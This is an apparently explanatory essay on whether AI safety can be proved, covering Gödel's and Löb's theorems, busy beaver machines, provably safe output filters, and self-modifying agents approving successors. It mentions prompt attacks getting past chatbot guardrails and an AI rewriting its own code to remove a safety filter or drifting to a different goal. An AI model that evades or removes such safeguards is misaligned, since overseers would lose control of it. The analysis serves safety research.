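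The machine has only 430 instructions, so its description would fit on a few pages. An engineer could wire it to the hospital pump so that the pump would deliver a lethal dose if the machine halted. If ZFC is consistent, the pump would be safe, but no proof from the ZFC axioms could establish that it is. Even a small system with no intelligence can therefore be safe without being provably safe from given axioms.

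The machine also limits what ZFC can prove about the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(215) could run the 215-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never halt. A consistent ZFC therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215), or of BB(n) for any larger n. Aaronson writes in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that once the axioms are fixed, "only finitely many values of the function can ever be proved". Adding the true value of BB(215) to Peano arithmetic as an axiom is enough to prove that ZFC is consistent.

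Nobody knows how small such a machine can be. The Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each machine with up to five states halts, using methods that ZFC can reproduce. The smallest machine whose halting behavior ZFC cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough.

The six-state machine Antihydra shows how hard it is to tell an unprovable statement from one that nobody has proved yet. It starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the list ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so almost everyone expects it to run forever, but nobody has proved that it does or shown that ZFC can't prove it. In 1965 James Randels described a machine that would halt only if Fermat's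 Last Theorem was false, and it was in the same position until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

### Adding axioms

A program can be unprovably safe only relative to particular axioms. ZFC cannot prove that the 215-state machine never halts, but some formal systems already in use can. SnO2WMaN (2025), in *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10*, reported that a project to formalise logic had proved Con(ZFC) in Lean. Together with Glazer's verification, that proof shows that the machine never halts, and therefore that the pump is safe.

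Lean can prove more than ZFC because it rests on stronger assumptions. It is as strong as ZFC plus the assumption that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove any exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, showed that Lean and this extended theory prove exactly the same statements within a large class, which includes every statement that a given program never does a given harm.

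The extra strength can come from a system's rules of inference rather than from an additional axiom. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, removed all three of Lean's standard axioms and kept only the principle that every statement is either true or false. Researchers had expected the remaining system to be much weaker than set theory, but Carneiro gave a computer-checked proof in it that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent. ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so even this system can prove the pump safe. A developer who wants to know what a verification tool assumes therefore has to check its rules of inference as well as its axioms.

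In November 2026 theHigherGeometer quoted a report of a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. This does not beat the record of 215 states, because New Foundations is weaker than ZFC. If New Foundations is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever, but ZFC can.

A proof in Lean that ZFC is consistent will do little to reassure someone who suspects that ZFC is inconsistent, because they have at least as much reason to suspect Lean. But anyone who relies on proofs in ZFC already assumes that ZFC is consistent, so accepting Con(ZFC) as an axiom adds very little to their assumptions.

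Adding Con(T) creates a stronger system T<sub>1</sub>, which cannot prove its own consistency either. A new version of Q can search T<sub>1</sub> for contradictions, and T<sub>1</sub> cannot prove that version safe. Adding Con(T<sub>1</sub>) gives T<sub>2</sub>, and so on. A logician can then combine all the finite stages into a stage called ω, the first infinite ordinal, and add the consistency of that stage to reach ω + 1.

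In 1939 Alan Turing proved that for every true statement of the form "this program never does harm", some way of writing down the stages of this process leads to a proof of it by stage ω + 1. This does not close the gap as completely as it seems to, because, as *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) points out, the result relies on non-standard definitions of the axioms. The trick works as follows for a program P.

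1. Define the axioms of stage ω as the combined axioms of all the finite stages, with one condition. If P ever does harm, the list also includes an axiom stating that this very list is consistent.
2. At stage ω + 1, add the axiom that the list is consistent.
3. Suppose that P does harm at some point. The list then proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. This contradicts the axiom from step 2, so P never does harm.

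If P is safe, the condition never takes effect and the axioms are the usual ones. But the same steps also "prove" that a harmful P is safe, in which case the axiom from step 2 is false and the system is inconsistent. A person would therefore have to know whether P is safe before they could trust the proof.

In 1962, Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result by replacing the consistency axioms with a stronger principle, roughly that if T proves a claim about each number separately, the claim is true of every number. With suitably chosen stages, this leads to a proof of every true statement of arithmetic, including statements about liveness. Choosing the stages is again the obstacle. Some single sequences of stages eventually prove every arithmetical truth, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the truths themselves.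 Feferman emphasised that the results are of little help in finding out what is true.

The general argument also applies to any rule for adding axioms that a computer can carry out. All the axioms the rule will ever add make up one formal system with checkable axioms, and if that system is sound, there are still infinitely many safe programs that it cannot prove safe. People can prove any particular one of these programs safe by accepting a new axiom, provided that they have a reason to believe it.

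### Does this make friendliness unprovable?

In *Does Gödel's incompleteness theorem apply to AGI safety?*, an internet forum user asked whether the theorem might already make it impossible to solve AI safety within a single formal system. One person replied that it was "an issue, but not an insurmountable one". Several papers argue for a more pessimistic answer.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that any formal system F that can describe a highly general AI must include arithmetic, so Gödel's theorems apply to F. Some safe AI systems therefore cannot be proven safe in F, and a verifier that uses F must either fail to certify some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. Such safe but unprovable systems do exist, and Q is one of them, but failing to recognise Q as safe does not make a verifier worse at checking other programs. The result matters to AI developers only if the system they want to build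 is also an exception, and the paper gives no argument that it would be.

A proof about a system also does not have to describe everything the system can do. For example, the heater's learning component could search ZFC for contradictions without affecting the proof that no reading exceeds 23 degrees.

The paper also makes a mistake before it reaches Gödel's theorems. It presents designers with a dilemma between first-order logic, in which one can speak of all numbers, and second-order logic, in which one can also speak of all sets of numbers. Gumbau Mezquita writes that first-order logic is too weak and "does not contain PA", where PA is Peano arithmetic. But Peano arithmetic is itself a first-order theory. It has a few axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each property that its language can express. First-order logic does not include these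 axioms, but anyone can add them. ZFC is also a first-order theory, and it is strong enough to prove everything that Peano arithmetic proves.

No first-order theory describes the whole numbers uniquely. Peano arithmetic also fits non-standard number systems, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Its proofs are still reliable, because whatever it proves holds in every number system that fits the axioms, including the ordinary one. The completeness theorem in Gödel's 1929 dissertation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* describes, gives the converse, that a first-order theory proves every statement that holds in all the structures that fit its axioms. A consistent T cannot prove Con(T) because Con(T) fails in some non-standard structure, where a "proof" of non-standard length ends in a contradiction. Gödel's incompleteness theorems still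 apply to F, as Gumbau Mezquita concludes, but there is no dilemma, because designers can use an ordinary first-order system and accept that it leaves some questions open.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* starts from the order "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. It compares such orders to Gödel's unprovable statements and concludes that Gödel's theorem makes explicit control of AI impossible. The comparison fails because Gödel's statements are not contradictory. "M never halts on its own code" is true, but T cannot prove it. The fact that nobody can obey one badly formed order is also no evidence about whether an AI will obey "never exceed this dose".

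Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies incompleteness to chatbots. An organisation adopts a policy about which prompts its AI system should block, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and uses a checker that accepts a claim only if it comes with a valid proof. Vassilev's main theorem is that no such checker can verify every truth about the blocked prompts. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

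The conclusion depends on which true claim the checker cannot verify. Vassilev first gives "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a claim the checker might have to verify, but the proof instead uses the claim that every algorithm that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits. The result is a version of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin.

1. There are only finitely many algorithms of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so for some of them every algorithm is longer than n bits.
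2. Suppose the checker could verify this for some prompt. A simple program could then search through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which it found a valid proof.
3. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits to write down. For large n, it is much shorter than n bits.
4. The program would then be a short algorithm that outputs a prompt which, according to the proof, has no short algorithm. So the checker can never verify the claim for any prompt.

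The argument shows that a checker cannot always verify how hard a prompt is to compress, not that it fails to recognise harmful prompts. A policy that blocks every prompt satisfies all the conditions of the theorem, so there are truths about the compressibility of blocked prompts that no checker can verify, but no prompt gets through. The search in step 2 also needs a way to tell which prompts the policy forbids, so the proof assumes the ability it is supposed to rule out.

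Vassilev also offers a version for real AI systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. In one case of the proof, short algorithms can output all the blocked prompts, so the claim about long algorithms is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker does not verify the claim. But the theorem requires a true claim that the checker cannot verify, and a good checker should not verify a false one.

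Vassilev cites recent tests in which prompt-based attacks got past the guardrails of current AI agents nearly every time. These tests are much better evidence for the practical warning than the theorem is, and they fit Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the policy.

Showing that ZFC cannot prove a particular AI design safe requires a mathematical argument about that design, usually a proof that its safety would imply the consistency of ZFC, as the safety of Q does. None of these papers gives such an argument for a system anyone would want to build. The most plausible candidate is an AI that takes an action whenever ZFC proves the action harmless. Its safety depends on the reliability of ZFC's proofs, and Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second theorem, limits what ZFC can prove about that reliability.

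In many other cases, designers can avoid the gap by rewriting the program. If a computer can recognise a harmful action before the system carries it out, a programmer can add a filter to any program P that checks each action and blocks the harmful ones. Even a weak T can prove the new program safe, because the proof depends only on the filter. If P was already safe, the filter never blocks anything and the new program acts exactly as P does. For the pump, the filter can be a limit on the dose. Q would still search for contradictions forever, but a simple proof would show that the pump never delivers a lethal dose. A filter that recognises harmful medical advice is much harder to write.

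## Designing a system so that its safety can be proved, and what that costs

A designer who wants a proof of safety can choose the proof first and then build the system to fit it. The dose limit on the hospital pump was a small example. Melo and colleagues describe a general version that works even for AI models too complicated for anyone to analyse. It takes extra computing time, loses some useful answers, and does not add to the system's capabilities.

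### An output filter

The design starts with a model M, which may be a neural network with billions of parameters. It reuses the judge function J, where J(i, o) is True if output o is acceptable for input i. For each input i, the designers also choose a default output d(i), such as a refusal, for which they already know that J(i, d(i)) is True. When an input i arrives, the filtered system takes these steps.

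1. It runs M on i, up to a fixed time limit.
2. If M produces an output o in time, it computes J(i, o).
3. If the result is True, it releases o.
4. If the result is False, or if M ran out of time, it releases d(i).

The proof of safety has two cases. If the system releases an output in step 3, J has just approved it. If it releases an output in step 4, that output is d(i), which the designers chose so that J would approve it. J therefore approves every output the system releases.

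This covers every possible input and uses no facts about M, which could be badly trained or even hostile. A formal system T only has to prove that J always finishes and that J approves every default.

Melo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that reports its confidence that an image shows a cat. The number should lie between 0 and 1. Training does not guarantee this, but a final step that turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1 does, and the proof takes one line however large the network is. The proof does not show that the confidence is accurate, because a network that reports 0.9 for every dog would also stay between 0 and 1.

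If M is already safe, meaning that it always finishes in time and J approves all its outputs, then the filter, like the dose limit, doesn't change those outputs. Even then, T may be able to prove that the filtered system is safe but not that M is.

For example, suppose M prescribes a dose for patient number n. It checks the first n proofs in T and prescribes the usual dose, unless one of them proves that 0 = 1, in which case it prescribes a lethal one. If T is consistent, every patient gets the usual dose, but T cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving Con(T). Once a filter blocks lethal doses, T can easily prove that no patient gets one. Whether T can prove a program safe therefore depends on the program's code as well as its behavior.

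T still cannot prove that the filter never blocks anything. If it could, it could also prove that M never prescribes a lethal dose, and therefore that T itself is consistent. The designers can prove that the system is safe, but they cannot prove from T alone that the filter never blocks a good answer. In practice they would count how often the system falls back on its default.

### What the filter needs

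The judge must be a program that always finishes and never approves an unacceptable output, but it may reject some acceptable ones. This leeway helps when no algorithm can recognise exactly the acceptable outputs. For instance, if M writes software, Rice's theorem rules out a judge that approves all harmless programs and no others. A judge can instead be designed to approve only programs that come with a checkable proof of harmlessness.

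If the judge J approves something harmful, the system is unsafe even though the theorem about the filter remains true. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty, and the filter does not solve this specification problem. The judge must also run every time someone uses the system, which adds to the running cost.

A safe default is easy to find for some systems and hard for others. A chatbot can usually refuse to answer, although refusing is dangerous when someone asks how to stop heavy bleeding. Whether a default is safe for a moving machine depends on what it has already done.

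A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The default action is to brake fully. A judge that rejects only actions that would cause a collision within the next second lets the car hold its speed at 60 metres from the obstacle, and again at 40 metres. At 20 metres the judge rejects holding the speed and the car brakes, but it still hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

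A better judge approves an action only if the car could still stop afterwards. At 60 metres it allows one more second at full speed, which leaves exactly the 40 metres needed to stop. At 40 metres it refuses another second, and the car brakes in time. The proof is by induction, as with the heater. The car starts out able to stop, and every approved or default action leaves it able to stop.

Some harms build up over several outputs, each of which looks fine. Every hour, a medical system might recommend one gram of paracetamol, a normal dose for an adult. A judge that checks each recommendation separately would approve them all, and the patient would take 24 grams in a day, six times the usual maximum. The judge's input must therefore include a record of earlier doses.

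Melo and colleagues raise a related problem about AI agents, which feed a language model's outputs back into it in a loop. A judge that checks one output guarantees little about the whole agent, and the loop may never end. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one, and a limit of around 2<sup>80</sup> steps. A computer that takes a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to reach that limit. The counter makes the agent's safety decidable in principle, but does not make an exhaustive check practical.

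People can prove an agent safe even if it never stops running, as long as each individual check finishes. The heater controller can run forever, and its proof covers every reading. Any violation of a safety property is complete after finitely many steps, so a judge with access to the whole history can block the step that would complete it. Some systems, such as one that controls a ventilator, would cause harm by stopping.

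Melo and colleagues propose building systems from parts proven to have a property, joined only by operations that preserve it. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so a finite chain of layers always finishes. Running the network in a loop until it produces a certain word does not preserve this property, because the network may never produce that word. Harmlessness is harder to preserve. A machine that dispenses bleach and one that dispenses ammonia may each be safe alone, but together they can produce a toxic gas.

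### Why usefulness is harder to prove

The filter works because the designers have a harmless output ready for every input. They don't have a useful one ready for every input, which is why they need M.

Suppose M searches for the prime factors of large numbers. The judge can check an answer by testing that the factors are prime and multiplying them, so every factorisation the system releases is correct. But proving that the system will find the factors within the time limit requires proving something about M.

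Even the most basic liveness property, that a program gives some answer to every input, can be true but unprovable, and rewriting the program may not help. Some programs take a whole number and return a whole number. A computer can go through the proofs of T one by one and, each time it finds a proof that such a program always answers, add that program to a list p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and so on. To compute a new function g(n), we run the nth program on the list with n as its input and add 1 to the answer. If the list started with three very simple programs, g would start like this.

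| Program | Answer to 1 | Answer to 2 | Answer to 3 | Value of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p<sub>1</sub>: always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | g(1) = 5 + 1 = 6 |
| p<sub>2</sub>: doubles the input | 2 | 4 | 6 | g(2) = 4 + 1 = 5 |
| p<sub>3</sub>: squares the input | 1 | 4 | 9 | g(3) = 9 + 1 = 10 |

If T is sound, every program on the list answers every input, so g has a value for every n, and a computer can find it by following the definition. But g differs from p<sub>1</sub> on input 1, from p<sub>2</sub> on input 2, and so on, so no program on the list computes g. Therefore, if a program computes g, T cannot prove that it always answers, because such a proof would put the program on the list.

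If the judge and the defaults meet the conditions above, a safe model has a filtered version that gives the same outputs and comes with a proof of safety. By contrast, T cannot prove, for any program that computes the function g, that the program always returns an output.

Adding the axiom Con(T) was enough to prove the contradiction-searching program Q safe, but it does not help with g. Suppose T + Con(T) proved that some program q for g always answers. A programmer could run q alongside a search for a contradiction in T, and return 0 if the search succeeds first. T alone could prove that this combination always answers, because q answers if T is consistent and the search succeeds if T is inconsistent. If T is sound, the search never succeeds, so the combination gives the same answers as q and computes g. But T cannot prove of any program for g that it always answers, so T + Con(T) cannot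 either.

A stronger axiom does work, namely that if T proves a program always answers, then it always does. Accepting this axiom means trusting T's proofs about liveness as well as T's consistency.

In practice, g is a very unusual function. If a program for g always finished within 2<sup>n</sup> steps, a programmer could add a timer that stops it at that point and returns 0. The timer would never go off, so the new program would still compute g, and T could prove that it always answers. But T cannot prove this of any program for g, so every such program takes more than 2<sup>n</sup> steps on some inputs. The same argument applies to any other time limit that T can prove to be finite for every n. Nobody would wait that long for a practical system, so a timer is enough to prove that it will answer, but it is much harder to prove that its answers will be good.

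### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proved a limit of this kind for one form of capability. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, studied programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. He allowed them unlimited time, memory and data. Such a predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is *n-powerful* if it learns every sequence of complexity n or less.

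No predictor learns every sequence that a computer can generate. For any predictor p, a programmer can write a program that always outputs the opposite of what p predicts. The program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence it generates is barely more complex than p. If p were much simpler than n bits, the sequence would have complexity below n, and p would fail to learn it and so would not be n-powerful, which means that powerful predictors must be complex.

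Such predictors do exist, and Legg gave a recipe for them. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough symbols, then uses one whose output matches the sequence so far to predict the next symbol. Once the sequence is long enough, only the h programs that never stop producing symbols get that far, so the predictor ends up using a correct one.

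The main theorem is that beyond some value of n, a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic cannot prove that any particular predictor is n-powerful. The proof resembles that of Chaitin's theorem on compressibility.

1. Write a program that searches the proofs of T for one that shows some predictor to be n-powerful, and outputs that predictor.
2. As in Chaitin's proof, this search program is much shorter than n bits when n is large.
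3. If the search succeeded for a large n, the predictor it found would have an equally short description. T could prove this by writing out the search.
4. T can also prove that no n-powerful predictor is much simpler than n bits. It would then contradict itself, so a consistent T contains no such proof.

Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of T, the limit on n is on the order of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short text message.

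Legg's conclusion that mathematics cannot discover powerful predictors beyond this point is a little too strong. The number h is smaller than 2<sup>n+1</sup>, so the recipe gives a finite list of candidates, one for each possible value of h. T can prove that at least one candidate is n-powerful, but it cannot prove which one.

Legg extended the result to systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. These systems have to predict which actions will bring rewards, so the most powerful ones must also be complex, and T cannot prove how powerful they are.

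The theorem has less bearing on practical AI than this suggests, because the sequences that cause the trouble take an extraordinary amount of time to compute. Legg also showed that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps. That covers any sequence that an ordinary computer could generate at a reasonable speed, and the proof is short. So a predictor can be proved capable of learning these sequences, but this one is far too slow to use. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps each, which comes to more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps for n = 100.

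### If capable, then safe

Legg also tried to prove a limit on Friendly AI itself. In September 2006 he wrote two blog posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" and, six days later, "Unprovability of friendly AI", which are both listed in the references of *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). According to a 2016 post on the blog Nintil, Legg believed at the time that a proof was in sight, but his sketch of it "wasn't solid".

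A reader of that post, jsevillamol, summarised what seemed to be its main argument as the claim that a proof that an AI is powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful, which Gödel-style limits rule out. Artir, who writes Nintil, pointed out that the sketch was independent of Legg's published theorem, so the sketch's failure does not affect the theorem.

jsevillamol's answer to the argument was to take the AI's power as given and prove only that if it is powerful, then it is safe. This is sound logic. A proof of "if A, then B" does not require a proof of A, and T can prove such a statement even when it cannot prove that the AI is powerful.

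However, a conditional proof offers no protection if its condition is false. Suppose engineers prove that a self-driving car will never hit a pedestrian as long as its software correctly predicts where pedestrians will walk. If the software is worse at this than they believe, the car may hit someone. The output filter avoids this problem because its proof holds no matter how well M performs. Designers can then prove that the system is safe and use tests to find out whether it is useful, since a disappointing answer in a test usually does little damage.

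jsevillamol cited MIRI's work on the prisoner's dilemma as an example of research in this direction. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. MIRI researchers proved that a certain idealised agent cooperates with an equivalent copy of itself when each can read the other's source code. The agent can solve the halting problem, which no real machine can do. jsevillamol expected that friendliness proved for agents like this would almost certainly carry over to real AI, with some caveats. That is doubtful, because a weaker agent may make mistakes that an ideal one would not. However, jsevillamol noted that a newer paper covered agents that computers can run. Artir saw a big gap between results about simple games and a proof that a full AI system is friendly, but later added a note to the post expressing more optimism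 about Friendly AI.

The filter shows that some guarantees do not require predicting what a far more intelligent system will do. We can prove that the pump will never deliver more than the limit without knowing which dose M will suggest. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee friendliness at all, because strong certainty about the future behaviour of far more intelligent beings seemed implausible to them. Their doubts are more convincing for friendliness as a whole, which they thought would require formal descriptions of both human values and the physical environment.

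### Systems that never make a false claim

A more recent theorem seems to show that safety and capability conflict directly. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers systems that can answer a question or abstain, and defines three properties.

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
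- It is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also has some chance of solving it.

They proved that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A, which always finishes and uses no randomness, reports whether programs always stop. A programmer writes a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A reports that the program always stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise, the program stops at once.

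If A is safe, it cannot answer that this program always stops, because giving that answer would make it false. So A gives some other answer, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that the program stops, but A can never report it. Humans can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI under the definition.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. The program receives a record of A's steps and checks that each one is valid, instead of running A.

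Here, a system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim. Giving a terrorist a correct recipe for a nerve agent doesn't make a system unsafe, but a single harmless multiplication error does. The theorem therefore does not show that a capable AI must harm people. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a revised version for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, replaces "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", terms that describe the result much better.

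The revised version also covers questions about harm. Suppose a system accurately reports whether programs ever enter harmful states, always finishes, and never enters a harmful state itself. A programmer can then write a program that does harm only if the system reports that the program is harmless. An accurate system will not report this, so the program is harmless, and people who trust the system can prove it.

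A time limit does not avoid the problem. For any number N, a programmer can write a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself will stop within N steps, stops if A answers no, and otherwise runs forever. If A answered no quickly, the program would stop within N steps and the answer would be false. People who trust A can therefore give a short proof that the program does not stop within N steps, but A must either run for nearly N steps or abstain.

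Panigrahy and Sharan also relaxed the ban on false claims. Under the relaxed rule, if a system answers "halts" in 60% of its runs on a program, the program must halt with a probability between 35% and 85%. For every system that follows this rule and always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with at least 99% probability, but the system always abstains on it.

The demanding part of the theorem is its definition of AGI, which a system fails to meet if there is even one problem it cannot solve. People fail this standard too. Suppose a program asks Alice whether the program itself always stops, then runs forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. If Alice always answers and never makes a false claim, she cannot say yes, but Bob, who trusts her, can prove that the program stops. Alice can likewise solve a similar problem built around Bob that he cannot. Neither matches the other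 on every problem, but this is no reason to think that either reasons badly.

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they do not claim that humans reason better than AI in general. They add that retraining A to handle its troublesome program produces a new system with a troublesome program of its own. This is true, but the new system may handle the old program, so the theorem does not identify any single problem that no accurate system can solve.

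An accurate system that sometimes abstains would be good enough to serve as the judge in an output filter. The filter would release the default output whenever the judge abstained. It would therefore block these self-referential programs even though they are harmless, but nobody is likely to need them.

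## An AI that must prove its successors safe

An output filter protects people only while it stays in place. An AI that can rewrite its own code may be able to remove the filter or build a new system without one. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI itself to prove, before each change, that its successor would still be friendly. He wanted proof mainly because small risks add up when an AI changes itself a very large number of times.

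### How small risks add up

If an AI makes N changes, and each has an independent probability p of causing a fatal error, its chance of avoiding one is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For small p this is very close to e<sup>−pN</sup>, where e is about 2.718. For a billion changes, the results are as follows.

| Risk per change | Chance of surviving a billion changes |
|---|---|
| One in a million | e<sup>−1000</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−435</sup> |
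| One in a billion | e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37% |
| One in 100 billion | About 99% |

Establishing the lowest of these risks by testing alone is impractical, because 95% confidence would require about 300 billion independent trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because many errors have a common cause, such as a flaw in the original design. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the design contains a fatal flaw, and that a design without the flaw never fails. The chance of surviving any number of changes is then at least 99%. Early successes are evidence against a flaw that often causes failures, but only very weak evidence against one that rarely does. A flaw that ruins one change in a million has a 99.9% chance of not appearing in the first thousand.

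The risk may also fall as the AI gets better at checking its own work. If the first change carries a 1% risk and each later change carries a tenth of the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 1.2% forever. But the risk has to keep falling. An AI whose checks stopped improving at a risk of one in ten billion per change would still have almost a 10% chance of failing during the next billion changes.

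Not every error is fatal, either. If later versions repaired 999 of every 1,000 errors before they did lasting damage, an error rate of one in a million would become a fatal rate of one in a billion, and the chance of survival would rise from practically nothing to 37%. But later versions are least likely to correct the errors that matter most for friendliness. An AI has a reason to fix a bug in its arithmetic, because bad arithmetic interferes with almost any goal. An AI that has drifted to a different goal has no such reason to change back, and a bug in the code that evaluates changes may prevent the AI from noticing that same bug.

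A statistical argument can bound the total risk without a proof about each change. Suppose every version has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means an unrecoverable catastrophe, and the expected score of the next version is never lower than the current score. Mathematicians call such a sequence of scores a submartingale. If the first version scores 0.99, the expected score at any later time is at least 0.99. Since no score exceeds 1, the chance that the score is still above 0 must be at least 99%. The difficulty is finding a score for a real AI that we have reason to believe has this property.

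Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that designers need some reason why the risks won't accumulate, but not that an AI without proofs is doomed. Proofs would supply such a reason. If T is sound and the checker works, a billion proofs are all correct. The remaining risk is that T is unsound and many proofs fail together, but people take that risk only once.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is an obstacle for an AI that relies on proofs to approve its successors. Let T be a formal system with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic, and let P be any statement. The theorem is that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

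The second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, gives a short proof.

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". T then also proves "if P is false, T does not prove P".
2. Let T* be T with the extra axiom "P is false". T* proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T* were inconsistent, the assumption that P is false would lead to a contradiction in T, so T would prove P. T* can follow this reasoning too, and it has just ruled out the conclusion. So T* proves its own consistency.
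4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T* is inconsistent.
5. The assumption that P is false therefore does lead to a contradiction in T, so T proves P.

People who use T normally believe that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for a particular statement P only if it already proves P, so the assurance adds nothing.

### Why an AI cannot approve its own equal

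Consider an AI, A, that controls the pumps in a hospital. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. A could replace itself with B, a faster program that follows the same rule. Replacing itself is also an action, so A must first find a proof in T that the replacement is safe.

1. A has to prove that every action B will ever take is safe.
2. From B's code, A can prove that B takes an action only if T proves the action safe.
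3. To finish the argument, A needs the statement "if T proves an action safe, then it is safe", for every action open to B.
4. If T proved that statement, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every one of those actions safe, including a lethal dose.

A sound T therefore does not prove it. Anyone outside who believes that T is sound can conclude that B is as safe as A, but A can't reach this conclusion in T, even if B is an exact copy of A. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

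A could avoid the problem by proving that each of B's future actions is safe. That would defeat the purpose of building B, which is to find good actions that A has not thought of. A may also be unable to work out what B will do. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent inside its environment must rely on models small enough to fit there, and a detailed simulation of a much larger successor may not fit. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein), includes this problem as "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

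A better way around the obstacle is to choose successors whose safety does not depend on T's reliability. If B's code contains a simple dose limit, A can prove that B never exceeds it, whatever B's reasons for choosing a dose. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic when it treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor. The obstacle arises when the only reason to expect safe behaviour is that the successor will have proved its actions safe. Yudkowsky's supporters expected this to be the usual case, because nobody can now examine the design of the millionth version, so the argument for its safety would have to be that a careful predecessor approved it.

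Adding the axiom "whatever T proves is true" to a sound system T gives a stronger system that is still sound. But the axiom covers only proofs in T, so an AI that uses the stronger system still cannot approve a successor that uses the same system. If the axiom instead covered every proof in the new system, including proofs that use the axiom itself, then by Löb's theorem the system would prove everything. MIRI researchers illustrated this danger with what they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI must order a vaccine at some point, with no deadline, and hands over to a new version every night. Each version orders the vaccine at once unless it can prove that a later version will. If all the versions use a system with an axiom that covers its own proofs, today's version can reason that tomorrow's version will either order the vaccine or wait because it has proved that a later one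 will. By the axiom, anything tomorrow's version proves is true, so in either case a later version will order the vaccine. Today's version therefore waits, every later version does the same, and the vaccine is never ordered.

Löb's theorem can also produce cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose two FairBots can read each other's code, and let P be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves P, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. T can prove this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem T proves P. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, without checking that they are copies of each other. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified the argument by machine.

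The same trick does not make successors safe. A FairBot cooperates because a proof exists, so the proof helps make its own conclusion true, whereas an AI's proof that a dose of medicine is safe has no effect on whether the dose is safe.

### Weaker axioms for each successor

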